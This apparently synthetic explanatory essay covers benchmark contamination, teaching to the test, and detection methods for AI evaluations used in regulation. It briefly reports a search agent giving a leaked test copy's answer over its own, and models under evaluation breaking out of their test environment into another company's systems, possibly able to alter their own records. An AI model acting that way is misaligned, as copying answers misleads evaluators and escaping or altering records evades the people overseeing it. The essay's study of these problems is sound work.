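# AI Benchmarks as a Basis for Regulation: Contamination, Teaching to the Test, and Hidden, Refreshed and Independent Testing

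## What benchmarks are and what changes when a rule depends on them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare or judge AI models. The tasks might be multiple-choice physics questions, programming problems that a computer can mark, or requests that a safe model ought to refuse. Researchers built benchmarks to track their own progress, and a few changed the direction of the field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two examples. In 1987, results on a speech-recognition benchmark from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency showed that the best AI of the day could not outperform simple statistical methods, and interest and funding declined. Interest returned in 2012, when an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs label photographs.

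Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) note in *Validating Claims About AI* that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act already uses benchmark performance to sort models by risk. They warn that if a benchmark does not measure what matters for safety, it can create a false sense of security about an unsafe system or lead to needless restrictions on a safe one.

Even a well-chosen benchmark can give a wrong result if too much information about it reaches the model or its developer beforehand. Contamination occurs when a model gets information about a test's answers other than by using the ability being tested. Teaching to the test means raising a score by preparing for the known test instead of developing the wider ability it represents. Schools have long had both problems, and both matter more when a decision depends on the result.

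### What a score is, and how far luck can move it

AI models learn from examples, called training data. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts the examples well. A large language model has billions of these numbers, and its training data includes a great deal of the public web. A model can do well on its training data just by storing it, so testers set aside other examples, called the test set, and measure the model on those. The benchmark score is usually the share of the test set that the model gets right.

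Nobody much cares about the particular questions in a test set. They stand in for a far larger pool of questions that the testers could have asked, in the way that a thousand people in an opinion poll stand in for a country. A different draw from the pool would give a slightly different score, and statisticians call this variation sampling error. The standard error measures its typical size. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, it is

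√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A model that gets 80% right on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% range is roughly two standard errors either side, so the model's accuracy over the whole pool plausibly lies anywhere between 76.5% and 83.5%. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. Well-known benchmarks are often no bigger than this example: GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which experts with PhDs score only 65%, has 448. Two models a couple of points apart on a test of that length may well be equally good. (Running both on the same questions sharpens the comparison somewhat, since a hard question tends to be hard for both.)

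Suppose a rule approves any model that scores at least 80% on a 500-question test, and a model would correctly answer 78% of the pool the questions are drawn from. It should fail, but it has about a one in seven chance of passing by luck. Now suppose the model memorized the answers to 100 of the test questions from its training data. It gets all of those right and about 78% of the other 400, which gives it a score of about 82%, and its chance of passing rises to more than nine in ten. The standard error doesn't reflect this problem, because it measures only the chance variation from drawing a sample of questions. Calculated from the new score, it is 1.7 points, slightly smaller than before. A longer test with the same share of leaked answers would shrink it further, but the score would still be inflated.

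### Steering and certifying

Whether such an error matters depends on how people use the score. A developer halfway through training uses benchmarks to choose between two versions of a model. For that choice, it hardly matters whether the true figures are 71% and 74% or 78% and 81%, as long as the better version scores higher. But a regulator deciding whether the finished model may go on sale needs the score itself to be accurate.

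Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, describes the developer's use of a benchmark as a compass and the regulator's as a certificate. The philosopher Michael Scriven named the same distinction in 1967. He used "formative evaluation" for testing during development, to improve what is being tested, and "summative evaluation" for testing at the end, to judge whether it works. The two differ in purpose, and who runs the test is only a rough guide to which kind it is. A company that holds back its own model until the model clears an internal pass mark is certifying it, even if no outsider is involved.

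A benchmark can rank models well but predict their accuracy poorly. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet and ran existing models on it. Koyejo reports that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost exactly the same order. A developer could therefore have used the old test set to choose the better of two models, but a buyer who took the old score as the share of new pictures a model would label correctly would have been off by more than ten points. The new pictures were also harder, so the drop alone doesn't show that anyone had trained on the answers.

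Rankings are not always reliable. Koyejo treats the ImageNet result as proof that a ranking can survive, but not as a guarantee that it will. If one developer has trained hard towards a test and its rival has not, the ranking will be wrong as well as the scores.

People who work with benchmarks seem to know from experience that guiding research and certifying a model are different uses. All the practitioners whom Amelia Hardy and colleagues interviewed used benchmarks to compare models. Academics found public benchmarks good enough for tracking research, but people in product and policy work often judged benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions, even ones their own organisations had built for the task. Koyejo attributes much of the public dispute over whether benchmarks are "broken" to critics attacking their use as certificates while researchers defend their use as guides. The more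 practical danger is that people take a score produced for one use and rely on it for the other without checking that it is suitable. For example, a developer publishes a score that guided its engineers, and a purchaser or an official treats it as a verdict on the model.

Who is harmed by a mistake also depends on how the benchmark is used. A developer who misreads a benchmark while using it to guide development pursues an improvement that was not there and wastes an expensive training run, but the developer chose that risk and can recover. When a model that is not ready passes a certification test, the harm falls on its users and anyone else it affects, who had no say in the measurement. The distinction is not absolute, since pursuing the wrong benchmark can shape a product that later hurts someone, but only if whoever decided to release it also missed the problem.

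Regulators are the worst placed to work around an unreliable benchmark. A product team that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot and change its mind, but a regulator mostly cannot try a model out on the public first. It can act afterwards, through audits, recalls or liability, or it can demand standard evidence beforehand, which has to hold up even though companies have a strong incentive to target whatever threshold the rule sets. Koyejo concludes that governance needs the strongest evidence where it has the least room to improvise. That seems right for approval before release. A rule that uses a score only to decide which models to examine more closely can tolerate a less accurate score, because a later step can correct the error.

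### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The problem with aiming for a required score is known as Goodhart's law, a name that comes from monetary policy. In the 1970s central banks tried to steer their economies by setting targets for growth in the money supply. In earlier data this growth had moved predictably with the rest of the economy, but the relationships then broke down. In a first-person account that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that some weakening was to be expected after the oil shock and the property bust of 1973–74, but that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked as a throwaway joke that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

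In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) explains that the regularities the law concerns are real but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. This carries over fairly easily to benchmarks. Suppose that across a hundred models, high scores on a chemistry test go with real skill in chemistry, and that this pattern arose while developers had limited reason to care about the test. A rule that makes the test a condition of sale gives them a reason, and the old pattern is then poor evidence of what new scores mean. A rule can also give developers a reason to score low, since a law that sorts models by risk may attach extra duties to high scores.

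Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe the general problem as overoptimization, in which people use a metric to improve a system and keep using it until further optimization is useless or harmful. On that reading, optimizing for a benchmark is fine up to a point, and is even the reason to have one.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, proposed a similar law in the same decade. He wrote that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", the more it will suffer from "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell went further than Goodhart by claiming that the activity being measured gets worse, in addition to the measure no longer working.

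One of Campbell's examples was an experiment in Texarkana in which private contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school and were paid according to how much each child's test scores rose. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors had taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied, correctly, that the agreed goal had been to raise scores on that one test. Campbell noted that nearly everyone thought teaching the answers was scandalous, but people disagreed about whether it was acceptable to drill children on similar questions from other tests. He thought achievement tests can be good indicators of learning under normal teaching, but lose that value when the scores become the goal of the teaching. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

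### An audit test in Kentucky

Better evidence came from Kentucky, which in the early 1990s began to judge its schools by a new state test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System, or KIRIS. Schools with large enough gains could earn rewards. According to Education Week (1994), a school whose scores fell five points or more below its 1992 baseline would be labeled a "school in crisis"; outside educators would run it, and its students could leave for other schools, though the state had postponed these sanctions until 1996. KIRIS combined performance tasks with conventional questions, and reformers hoped that such a test would be harder to coach for than a multiple-choice one.

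Scores on the state test rose sharply. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examines how much of the rise was real. Their main tool was an audit test, a second test that covered much the same subject matter but had no consequences for the schools. If children have become better readers, they should do better on both tests, but if teachers have only prepared them for the peculiarities of the state test, only their scores on that test should rise. The difference between the two gains is an estimate of the inflation.

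If one test has always been harder than another, comparing gains instead of scores cancels out the difference. The ImageNet retest compared scores, so a harder set of pictures and an overfitted model would look alike. Comparing gains requires the two tests to cover roughly the same ground. Kentucky was a good case because the designers of KIRIS had drawn partly on the frameworks of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that tests samples of pupils across the country. Koretz and Barron used NAEP as the audit for younger pupils and the ACT for high schools. The ACT is a college admissions test that matters a great deal to the student but carried no rewards or sanctions for the school.

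In fourth-grade reading, KIRIS scores rose sharply between 1992 and 1994. NAEP scores did not rise, and Koretz told Education Week in 2008 that they had fallen slightly. In fourth- and eighth-grade mathematics, NAEP scores rose about a quarter as much as KIRIS scores, but other states made similar progress over the same period without KIRIS, so even that gain is hard to credit to the reform. High-school KIRIS gains in reading and mathematics did not appear in ACT scores. In science, the ACT gain was a fifth of the KIRIS gain.

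Some of the missing gain could be real learning that NAEP and the ACT did not test, though it would have to be a lot of learning. Kentucky reused some KIRIS questions from year to year, and schools with large gains tended to do unusually well on the reused questions compared with the new ones, as one would expect if teachers had coached pupils on old papers. The researchers found this evidence more ambiguous than the comparison with outside tests, but teachers' accounts are consistent with it. In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills.

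When a panel that included Koretz told Kentucky's legislature in 1995 that the gains were exaggerated, the state's education commissioner, Thomas Boysen, took "strong exception" (Education Week, 1995). Richard Phelps raises a more interesting objection in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, arguing that high stakes do not inflate scores at all. He blames lax test security, whatever the stakes, and says the studies that blame accountability left out important variables. Kentucky's results cannot fully settle this, because KIRIS and NAEP differed in both stakes and security. NAEP put no pressure on schools, and teachers also had less chance to learn its questions. The result on reused questions even fits Phelps's explanation fairly well.

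Koretz told Education Week (2008) that teachers can prepare students for a test without a leaked paper, because its content, format, style or scoring is usually somewhat predictable. Even when a test is well designed, teachers can neglect whatever it leaves out. Poor security probably explains part of the score inflation in schools, but a test can be kept secret and still closely resemble last year's.

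Measurement specialists concluded from this work that evidence of a test's validity from low-stakes conditions is not enough to support using the test for accountability. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), from a standard handbook of the field, endorses that conclusion. It applies directly to AI rules, because a benchmark that tracked ability well when researchers used it to compare results has to be validated again once approval depends on the score.

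People have proposed three main ways to keep benchmarks useful under that pressure. The first is a held-out test set, whose questions are kept from the developer and out of the training data. The second is a refreshed benchmark, whose questions change on a schedule so that old answers lose their value. The last is third-party evaluation, in which a body other than the model's developer runs the test.

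## How answers reach a model before or during a test

A developer cannot train a model on test questions it has never had, but Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that keeping a test secret stops only one of the five ways in which answers reach a model. They classify contamination by the remedy that stops it, so that anyone who publishes or relies on a score can see which problems remain after the precautions taken. Earlier classifications mostly served people who build contamination detectors.

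Answers can reach a model by five routes. Four run through the training data, which may contain the test question itself, the document its author used to write it, a later event that settled the answer, or a pattern that many such questions follow. On the fifth, the model picks up the answer during the test. Whether any of this counts as contamination depends on what people take the score to show. A model that recalls a published case report arguably has some medical knowledge, but its recall is not evidence that it could diagnose a new patient. If a tester wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon, however, recall may be what the test should measure.

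### The question itself

A test leaks most directly when a question and its answer both appear in the training data. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for each of 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For 13.8% of them, the results contained much of the question's wording together with the correct answer. A model could easily have trained on those pages, though the search doesn't prove that any did.

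The copy need not be word for word. Angulo and colleagues include paraphrases and translations in this category because keeping the test private would have prevented them too. The usual filter looks for strings of words that appear in both the training data and the test, so it misses rephrased questions. In 2023 Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a fairly small model on rephrased test questions and raised its score to the level of GPT-4, a far larger model.

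In 2026, a German consortium accidentally trained its model, Soofi S, on rephrased test questions. Soofi S is an open model for German and English, funded by the federal economics ministry. Its training data included a small collection called QA-base, which the developers intended to fill with rephrased practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks. Many benchmarks have one portion for training and another for testing, and the software that assembled QA-base used their labels to tell them apart. GPQA, a graduate-level science test, has no training portion, but its test questions carry the default label "train" on Hugging Face, the website where researchers share datasets and models. The software therefore included rephrased versions of them in the training data, in both English and machine-translated German. Some came from GPQA Diamond, a subset on which developers often report scores.

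Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) disclosed the error in a revised version of *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, after outsiders spotted it in the published data. The model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4% during the phase of training that used QA-base, which made up only about 0.05% of that phase's data. The developers were tracking the score and noticed nothing odd. It climbed gradually, with no jump when the leaked questions came in, and other scores rose by similar amounts, with gains of 9 points on MMLU's science and technology questions and 18 on a programming test.

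Before the correction, The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model that tops* (2026) credited the training recipe with a 9.6-point gain on GPQA Diamond over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture. Working out how much of that gain came from the leak would probably require training the model again without the leaked questions.

The consortium withdrew its GPQA scores and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in its comparison, which left the ranking unchanged. An audit found the same labeling error for three more benchmarks, none of which had been used to evaluate Soofi S. The consortium now compares its training data with the test questions directly. Project members told The Decoder that the episode is an argument for openness, since outsiders could find the leak only because the data were public. They have a point, because if a company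 with secret training data had made the same mistake, outsiders would have seen only a slow improvement of an ordinary size.

### The document behind the question

Suppose a hospital writes its own secret test using published reports of patients with rare genetic diseases. Those reports are already on the web and very likely in the training data. Even if the test never leaks, a model can link the symptoms to the right gene because one of the reports did. Angulo and colleagues, who use a similar example, consider such a test contaminated from the moment someone creates it.

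They expect the problem wherever a test's author needs a documented answer to mark against, as in medicine, law and cybersecurity. They propose tracing each question to its sources and writing questions that require the model to combine several documents.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how many test answers a source can reveal. The paper tested Valyu Deep Research, an AI agent, meaning a model that can take actions such as searching or running programs on the way to an answer. Valyu seems to search curated collections, such as the medical database PubMed, instead of the general web. On 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, it never opened a page that contained both the question and the answer. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, it opened such a page for 78% of the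 questions. The agent found these pages during the test, but a model trained on PubMed would have had the same articles in its training data.

### Outcomes already on record

Tracing a question's sources does not help if the answer was published after them. A test might present the evidence available in 2015 and ask which gene causes a disease. If researchers identified the gene in 2019 and the model trained on text up to 2025, the model can recall the discovery, even though none of the documents behind the question contains it. Forecasting tests that use past events have the same problem. Even a newly written question can have it, and searching the training data for the question's text would find nothing.

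The remedy is to ask only about matters that were still unsettled at the model's training cutoff, the date after which no new material entered its training data. This works only if the tester knows the correct date. Developers report their own cutoffs, outsiders cannot verify them, and a later round of training can add newer material.

Researchers also use dates to test for contamination. If a model does well on questions about material from before its training cutoff and worse on later material, they usually infer that the earlier questions leaked. Zhang, Dev and colleagues found in *Test of Time* that this pattern depends heavily on how the questions are written. Fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from a set of documents produced a very different pattern over time from questions that a language model wrote from the same documents. A drop after the cutoff is therefore some evidence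 of a leak, but a steady score doesn't show that the test is uncontaminated.

### Familiar patterns

A question can be new, secret and about an unsettled matter, yet still be of a kind that appears many thousands of times in the training data. Angulo and colleagues, citing a 2024 study of mathematical word problems by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, report that models that score highly on newly written problems often fail when someone changes the names or numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. No particular question had leaked, and checking dates would not have helped, because a new problem can follow an old template.

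The proposed remedy uses the same method. Before scoring, the tester chooses a set of changes to the questions that should not affect their difficulty, then reports the model's scores on both the original and altered versions. A gap larger than chance would explain is evidence that the model relied on the template. Testers can also publish a procedure for generating new questions instead of a fixed list.

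Such gaps are hard to interpret. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions so that they described their subjects indirectly, and average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Two models lost about 15 points, while GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original wording, barely better than guessing among four options, so the setup was probably faulty. Even a cleaner experiment of this kind could not show whether a model had memorized a question or recognized a familiar template, and the rewording may simply have made some questions harder.

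Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that this route overlaps with a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability or risk it is said to measure. If a model solves word problems by recognizing templates, one could equally say that the test measured the wrong thing. They call it contamination if an excess of similar material in the training data produced the score. An outside tester usually cannot see a commercial model's training data and so often cannot tell which problem it is. The difference may not matter much to a regulator, since in both cases the score fails to support the claim someone wants to base on it.

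The correction to Soofi S dealt with the leaked test questions by dropping GPQA, but the model had still trained on rephrased practice questions from other benchmarks. Most developers would regard that as legitimate, though it does make the model familiar with the format of those tests.

### Answers found during the test

An agent that can search the web or read files may find the answer during a test, even if the answer wasn't in its training data. Sometimes the answer is in the test environment. Programming tests often ask an agent to fix an old bug in a real software project, and the project's stored history may contain the fix. The maintainers of SWE-bench, a well-known test of this kind, documented this problem in 2025. More often, the concern is that the agent will find the answer on the open web.

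In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured how often search agents find a test's answers online. They gave three Perplexity search agents the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to be very hard, and logged the pages that the agents retrieved. For about 3.4% of the questions, an agent found a copy of the test, including answers, that a third party had uploaded to Hugging Face. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, saw a different one in the uploaded copy, and gave the copy's answer instead.

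The agents did better on the questions with findable copies than on the rest, by more than 10 percentage points for one agent and by 20 for another. Those questions might have been easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which is much stronger evidence than the original gap that the copies were responsible.

The effect on the whole test is small, because even a loss of 15 percentage points on 3.4% of the questions lowers the total score by only about half a point. Han and colleagues argue that such amounts matter on a test where leading models are often a point or two apart. That is fair for rankings, but half a point would lift few models over a legal threshold. Their other results were weaker. On GPQA, the agents did no better overall on questions where they had found a copy. Search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never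 retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools could not read its dataset previews. But Hugging Face is only one website. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam also fell when the researchers limited searches to pages from before the test's release, so other pages that discuss or copy the questions may have helped too.

Leakage was heavier on medical tests, which exam-preparation sites have copied for years. Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on questions from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions, and it found the answers to nearly a quarter of them. On MedQA, the agent's current answer was right 8% of the time when it reached a page with the answer and 90% of the time one search step later, though the 8% includes steps where it had not yet given an answer. Finding only the benchmark's name, or the question without its answer,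 did not reliably help.

A high rate of leakage does not always mean an inflated score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it already scored 97% without web search and only rose to 99% with it. Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage inflated scores by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This appears to be the difference between Tongyi's score on all 149 (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which its searches returned no benchmark-related pages (20.8%). But they also report that the agent found an actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, which would account for about two points. The rest of the difference probably has another cause, such as one group of questions being easier than the other.

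To stop an agent from finding answers, testers can cut off its network access, remove answers from the files it can read, and review the record of what it did. Angulo and colleagues do not accept telling the model not to look as a safeguard, because that relies on the cooperation of the system being tested. Isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026 when models that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, but one incident does not show how often this happens. A system that has escaped may be able to alter its own record, so monitoring from outside the environment is then the only dependable way to notice the escape.

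How answers reach a model therefore depends on the particular test run. A benchmark's author can check once whether the questions are on the web, but can't guarantee that every later tester will switch off network access. The tester has to report whether it was off along with the score.

### How far secrecy protects a score

The claim that a private test set closes only the first of these routes seems right about the other three that run through training. Their leaked information comes from somewhere other than the test, so hiding the test cannot remove it.

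A private test set prevents a model from training on the test's questions and answers, but only makes answers harder to find during a run. The agents in both search experiments mostly found public copies of public tests. If the questions had never left the testers' own computers, there would have been no copies to find, which is why Wang and colleagues recommend private test sets. Even then, an agent could still find the source document on the web or the solution in a project's files.

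Secrecy keeps test answers from reaching a model directly only until the test leaks. The owner of a dataset on Hugging Face can restrict who downloads it, but anyone with access can upload an open copy. Running the test can also expose it. Simone Balloccu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by typing them into the web versions of commercial models.

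Angulo and colleagues have not yet tried their scheme on a broad collection of known contamination cases, so nobody knows how often its five categories would be enough. The scheme covers only text, and it deliberately excludes two problems that distort scores without giving the model any answers: evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is probably being tested) and tampering with the program that marks the test.

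### What published scores disclose

The same researchers checked how much the documents behind published scores reveal about contamination. They collected 41 documents: twelve system cards (the reports that companies issue with new models), twenty papers introducing benchmarks, and nine reports by outside testers. Two coders who had not helped design the coding scheme looked for eight pieces of information about the first capability score in each document. Three documents did not qualify. For the other 38, the table shows how many gave each item in full, how many at least mentioned it, and how well the coders agreed, measured by kappa. Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

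| Information about the score | Given in full | Given or mentioned | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results for separate groups of questions | 39% | 58% | 0.18 |
| Elicitation | 13% | 92% | 0.10 |
| Controls on leaked questions | 5% | 21% | 0.33 |
| Controls on source documents | 0% | 11% | 0.00 |
| Controls on known outcomes | 8% | 16% | 0.31 |
| Controls on familiar patterns | 8% | 11% | 0.00 |
| Controls on answers found during the test | 5% | 38% | 0.24 |
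| Whether the questions can be regenerated | 11% | 50% | 0.35 |

Elicitation means the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. All twelve system cards mentioned it, but none gave any of the eight items in full, including elicitation. No document of any kind addressed all five routes. The researchers had predicted that system cards would report elicitation more often than benchmark papers, but benchmark papers reported it more often. The method can understate what system cards report, because a card may cover dozens of evaluations and the coders looked only at the first.

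Agreement between the two coders was poor, although one coder who reread five documents largely matched their own first reading (kappa 0.84). The two kappas of zero are less bad than they look, because hardly any document discussed those routes and kappa can be very low when nearly every entry is the same. The disputes over answers found during the test are more serious. Ten of the last eighteen were about whether the item applied, which depended on whether the system could reach anything outside itself, and a clarification sent to both coders did not settle this. Depending on how one resolves these disputes, the share of documents that fully report such controls could be anywhere from 0% to 45%. An author who knew the study's hypotheses made the final decisions. It therefore seems safe to say that documents almost never deal with source material, but the 5% figure for answers found during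 the test is close to a guess.

Angulo and colleagues propose that every published score come with a short form covering four things: results for separate groups of questions, elicitation, contamination controls, and whether anyone can generate the questions afresh. Under contamination controls, the tester marks each of the five routes as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. An "unknown" should come with a reason: nobody outside the developer could find out, the tester did not check, or the tester knows but is keeping it confidential. This reason is probably the most useful part of the form for a regulator. A tester can check for familiar patterns and read the agent's records without help, so an "unknown" for either of those routes usually means that nobody looked. For the other three, the missing information is often the training data or the true cutoff date, which only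 the developer can supply.

The form relies on honesty, and its authors worry that people could write "controlled" in any of its five entries without evidence. Their worked example, for a test in clinical genomics, shows how easily that happens. The entry for answers found during the test is marked "controlled" because the network was off and someone had read the records. But nobody had monitored the test environment from outside, so the entry should read "unknown" under the form's rules, and the software that checks completed forms flags it.

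## Detecting contamination and measuring how much it raises scores

Researchers have developed several ways to check for contamination, most of which work without the training data. Some look for signs in the model's behavior that it was trained on the test, and others estimate how much lower its score would be on questions it hadn't seen. Regulators mostly need the estimate, because a model can be trained on a test without scoring any higher on it.

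### Searching the training data

The most direct method is to compare texts. An auditor cuts each test question into overlapping strings of words, searches the training data for them, and labels the question "dirty" if enough of it turns up and "clean" if not. The difference in accuracy between the two groups gives a rough estimate of how much contamination raises the score. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in 2020, and many developers have followed. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) notes that the published estimates differ widely. Meta estimated in its Llama 3 report that contamination may have raised scores by up to 8 percentage points on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag, two tests of everyday reasoning, while OpenAI concluded in its GPT-4 report that contamination had very little effect overall.

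Only someone with the training data can run this search, which usually means the developer. The search misses rephrased questions and also flags harmless matches. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia passages. If the training data includes Wikipedia, it will match the passages even if the model never saw the questions. The clean and dirty groups may also differ in difficulty, since a question that appears all over the web is probably familiar. Some of Meta's 14 points could come from that difference.

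### Reading the model's confidence

An auditor without access to the training data can look for contamination in the probabilities a model assigns to text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Training raises the probabilities of the tokens in the training texts. In membership inference, the auditor feeds the model a passage and averages the probabilities it gives to the tokens that actually come next. If the average is unusually high, the auditor infers that the model trained on the passage. One variant averages only the least probable tokens, because stock phrases are easy to predict even if the model never trained on the passage. Another compares the passage with slightly altered copies, whose probability should drop more if the model memorized the original.

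Some passages are predictable even to a model that has never seen them, which makes contamination harder to detect. For example, Huang, Wang and colleagues found in *Robust Membership Inference for Large Language Models under Adversarial Generative Corruption* that AI-written text misleads existing detection methods, even when it comes from a model other than the one being tested. Training may also leave only a faint trace. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) cites earlier findings that most older methods fail on large models because they train on enormous collections and usually process each document only once.

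*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition in which entrants used membership inference to distinguish files in the training data of StarCoder2, an open code model, from files it had not seen. The organizers first trained a simple word-counting program to tell the two groups apart and kept only the files it got wrong, so that nobody could win by spotting differences in vocabulary. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random training file as more likely to be training data than a random unseen file. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

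The winner, SERSEM, scored 0.773 on StarCoder2 and 0.753 on Mellum, a model the organizers had held back. The only other entry and three standard methods scored between 0.56 and 0.61. SERSEM gives extra weight to comments, long names and other marks of a human programmer. It also uses the model's internal activations, which outsiders cannot see in a commercial model. Even with a method this good, an auditor who wants to be nearly certain about each accusation can flag only a small fraction of the files the model trained on.

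An auditor can also combine weak signs of contamination from across a whole benchmark. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three such methods on 25 open models and got the right result in only 201 of 335 cases (60%).

The first experiment used an easy version of the problem, with samples of 2,000 documents from a collection whose training and test portions are public. LLM Dataset Inference, which compares the suspect documents with a reference set that the model being tested has certainly not seen, was right in 28 of 32 cases. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, which has a language model write the reference set, was right in 12. That number rose to 23 when the language model writing the set could learn from nearly the whole collection, but a benchmark rarely contains that much text. CoDeC checks whether showing the model being tested another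 item from the same set makes it less confident. It returned "contaminated" every time, so it was right in 16 cases.

LLM Dataset Inference did worse on real benchmarks. It wrongly indicated that OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, had trained on the practice questions of MMLU and DROP. This probably happened because a benchmark's practice and test portions differ in style or difficulty. It also failed to detect training on MedQA's practice questions in any of the medical models. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistics can supplement disclosure of the training data but can't replace it.

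### The order of the questions

Oren and colleagues found a way to test for contamination without the reference set. A published benchmark file lists its questions in some order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file should assign it no higher probability than any other order. A model trained on the file might assign the published order a higher probability, because it also learned which question follows which.

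The auditor joins the questions in their published order and has the model compute the probability of the whole text. The auditor then shuffles the questions and repeats the calculation many times. If *k* of *m* shuffles come out more probable than the published order, then

*p* = (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1).

Suppose the published order is likelier than all 999 shuffles. Then *k* = 0 and *p* = 1/1000. The reasoning is that there are 1,000 orderings in all, counting the published one, and for a model that never saw the file each is equally likely to come out on top. The published order would therefore win by luck once in a thousand times. If 49 shuffles had beaten it, *p* would be 50/1000, or 0.05. (The figure is not the probability that the model is clean. It is how often a clean model would give a result at least this extreme.)

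This version can't produce a *p* smaller than 1/(*m* + 1), and each shuffle takes computing time. The researchers therefore prefer to split the file into sections, compare the published order of each section with the average of its shuffles, and test whether the differences are positive on average. To check the method, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on ordinary text plus ten test sets, each planted between one and 100 times. The method detected all seven sets planted ten times or more, with very small values of *p*, and none of the three planted once. In a second trial, the detection threshold was about four copies.

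The test gave little sign of contamination in five existing open models. The smallest p-value, 0.001, was for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. Oren and colleagues report 38 results, and the chance that at least one would be that low by luck is roughly 4%, so they sensibly treat it as borderline.

A positive result from this test is unusually strong evidence of contamination, but the test has strict requirements. The auditor needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The order of questions in the file must be arbitrary, and the researchers suspect that at least 14 of MMLU's 57 files don't meet this condition. The model must also have been trained on the questions verbatim and in the same order. The test would probably have missed the rephrased questions in Soofi S's training data.

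### What a negative result is worth

"No evidence of contamination" can mean that the model is clean or that the audit was too weak to find anything. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show how to tell these apart. They take a detector's average score on questions the model has seen, subtract its average on unseen ones, and divide by the standard deviation of the unseen scores. Call the result *e*. On a test of *m* questions, an audit that raises false alarms 5% of the time has an 80% chance of catching a leak only if the leaked share of the questions is at least about

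2.49/(*e*√*m*).

If a detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width, the competition's weaker methods, with an AUC near 0.6, have an *e* of about 0.36. On a 500-question test, they could reliably detect a leak only if it covered about 31% of the questions. SERSEM's AUC corresponds to an *e* of about 1.05, so it would need only 11%. The weaker methods would miss the 20% leak in the earlier pass-mark example about half the time.

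Those figures are probably optimistic, because a test question contains less text than a file of code and a well-matched set of unseen questions is hard to find. The formula is also only a guide, because it gave unreliable sample sizes for small audits in all nine settings where Shihab and colleagues could check it properly. They recommend simulating the planned audit beforehand. They also planted reading questions in a small model's training data and found that verbatim copies left the strongest trace, paraphrases a weaker one, and copies with shuffled words the weakest. A developer can therefore report a negative result in good faith after an audit that had little chance of detecting contamination.

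### Altered questions and fresh twins

Other methods examine scores instead of training data. Comparing a model's accuracy on original and altered questions requires only its answers, so this method works on any commercial model. However, a difference between the two scores can be hard to interpret, as it was with the reworded MMLU questions.

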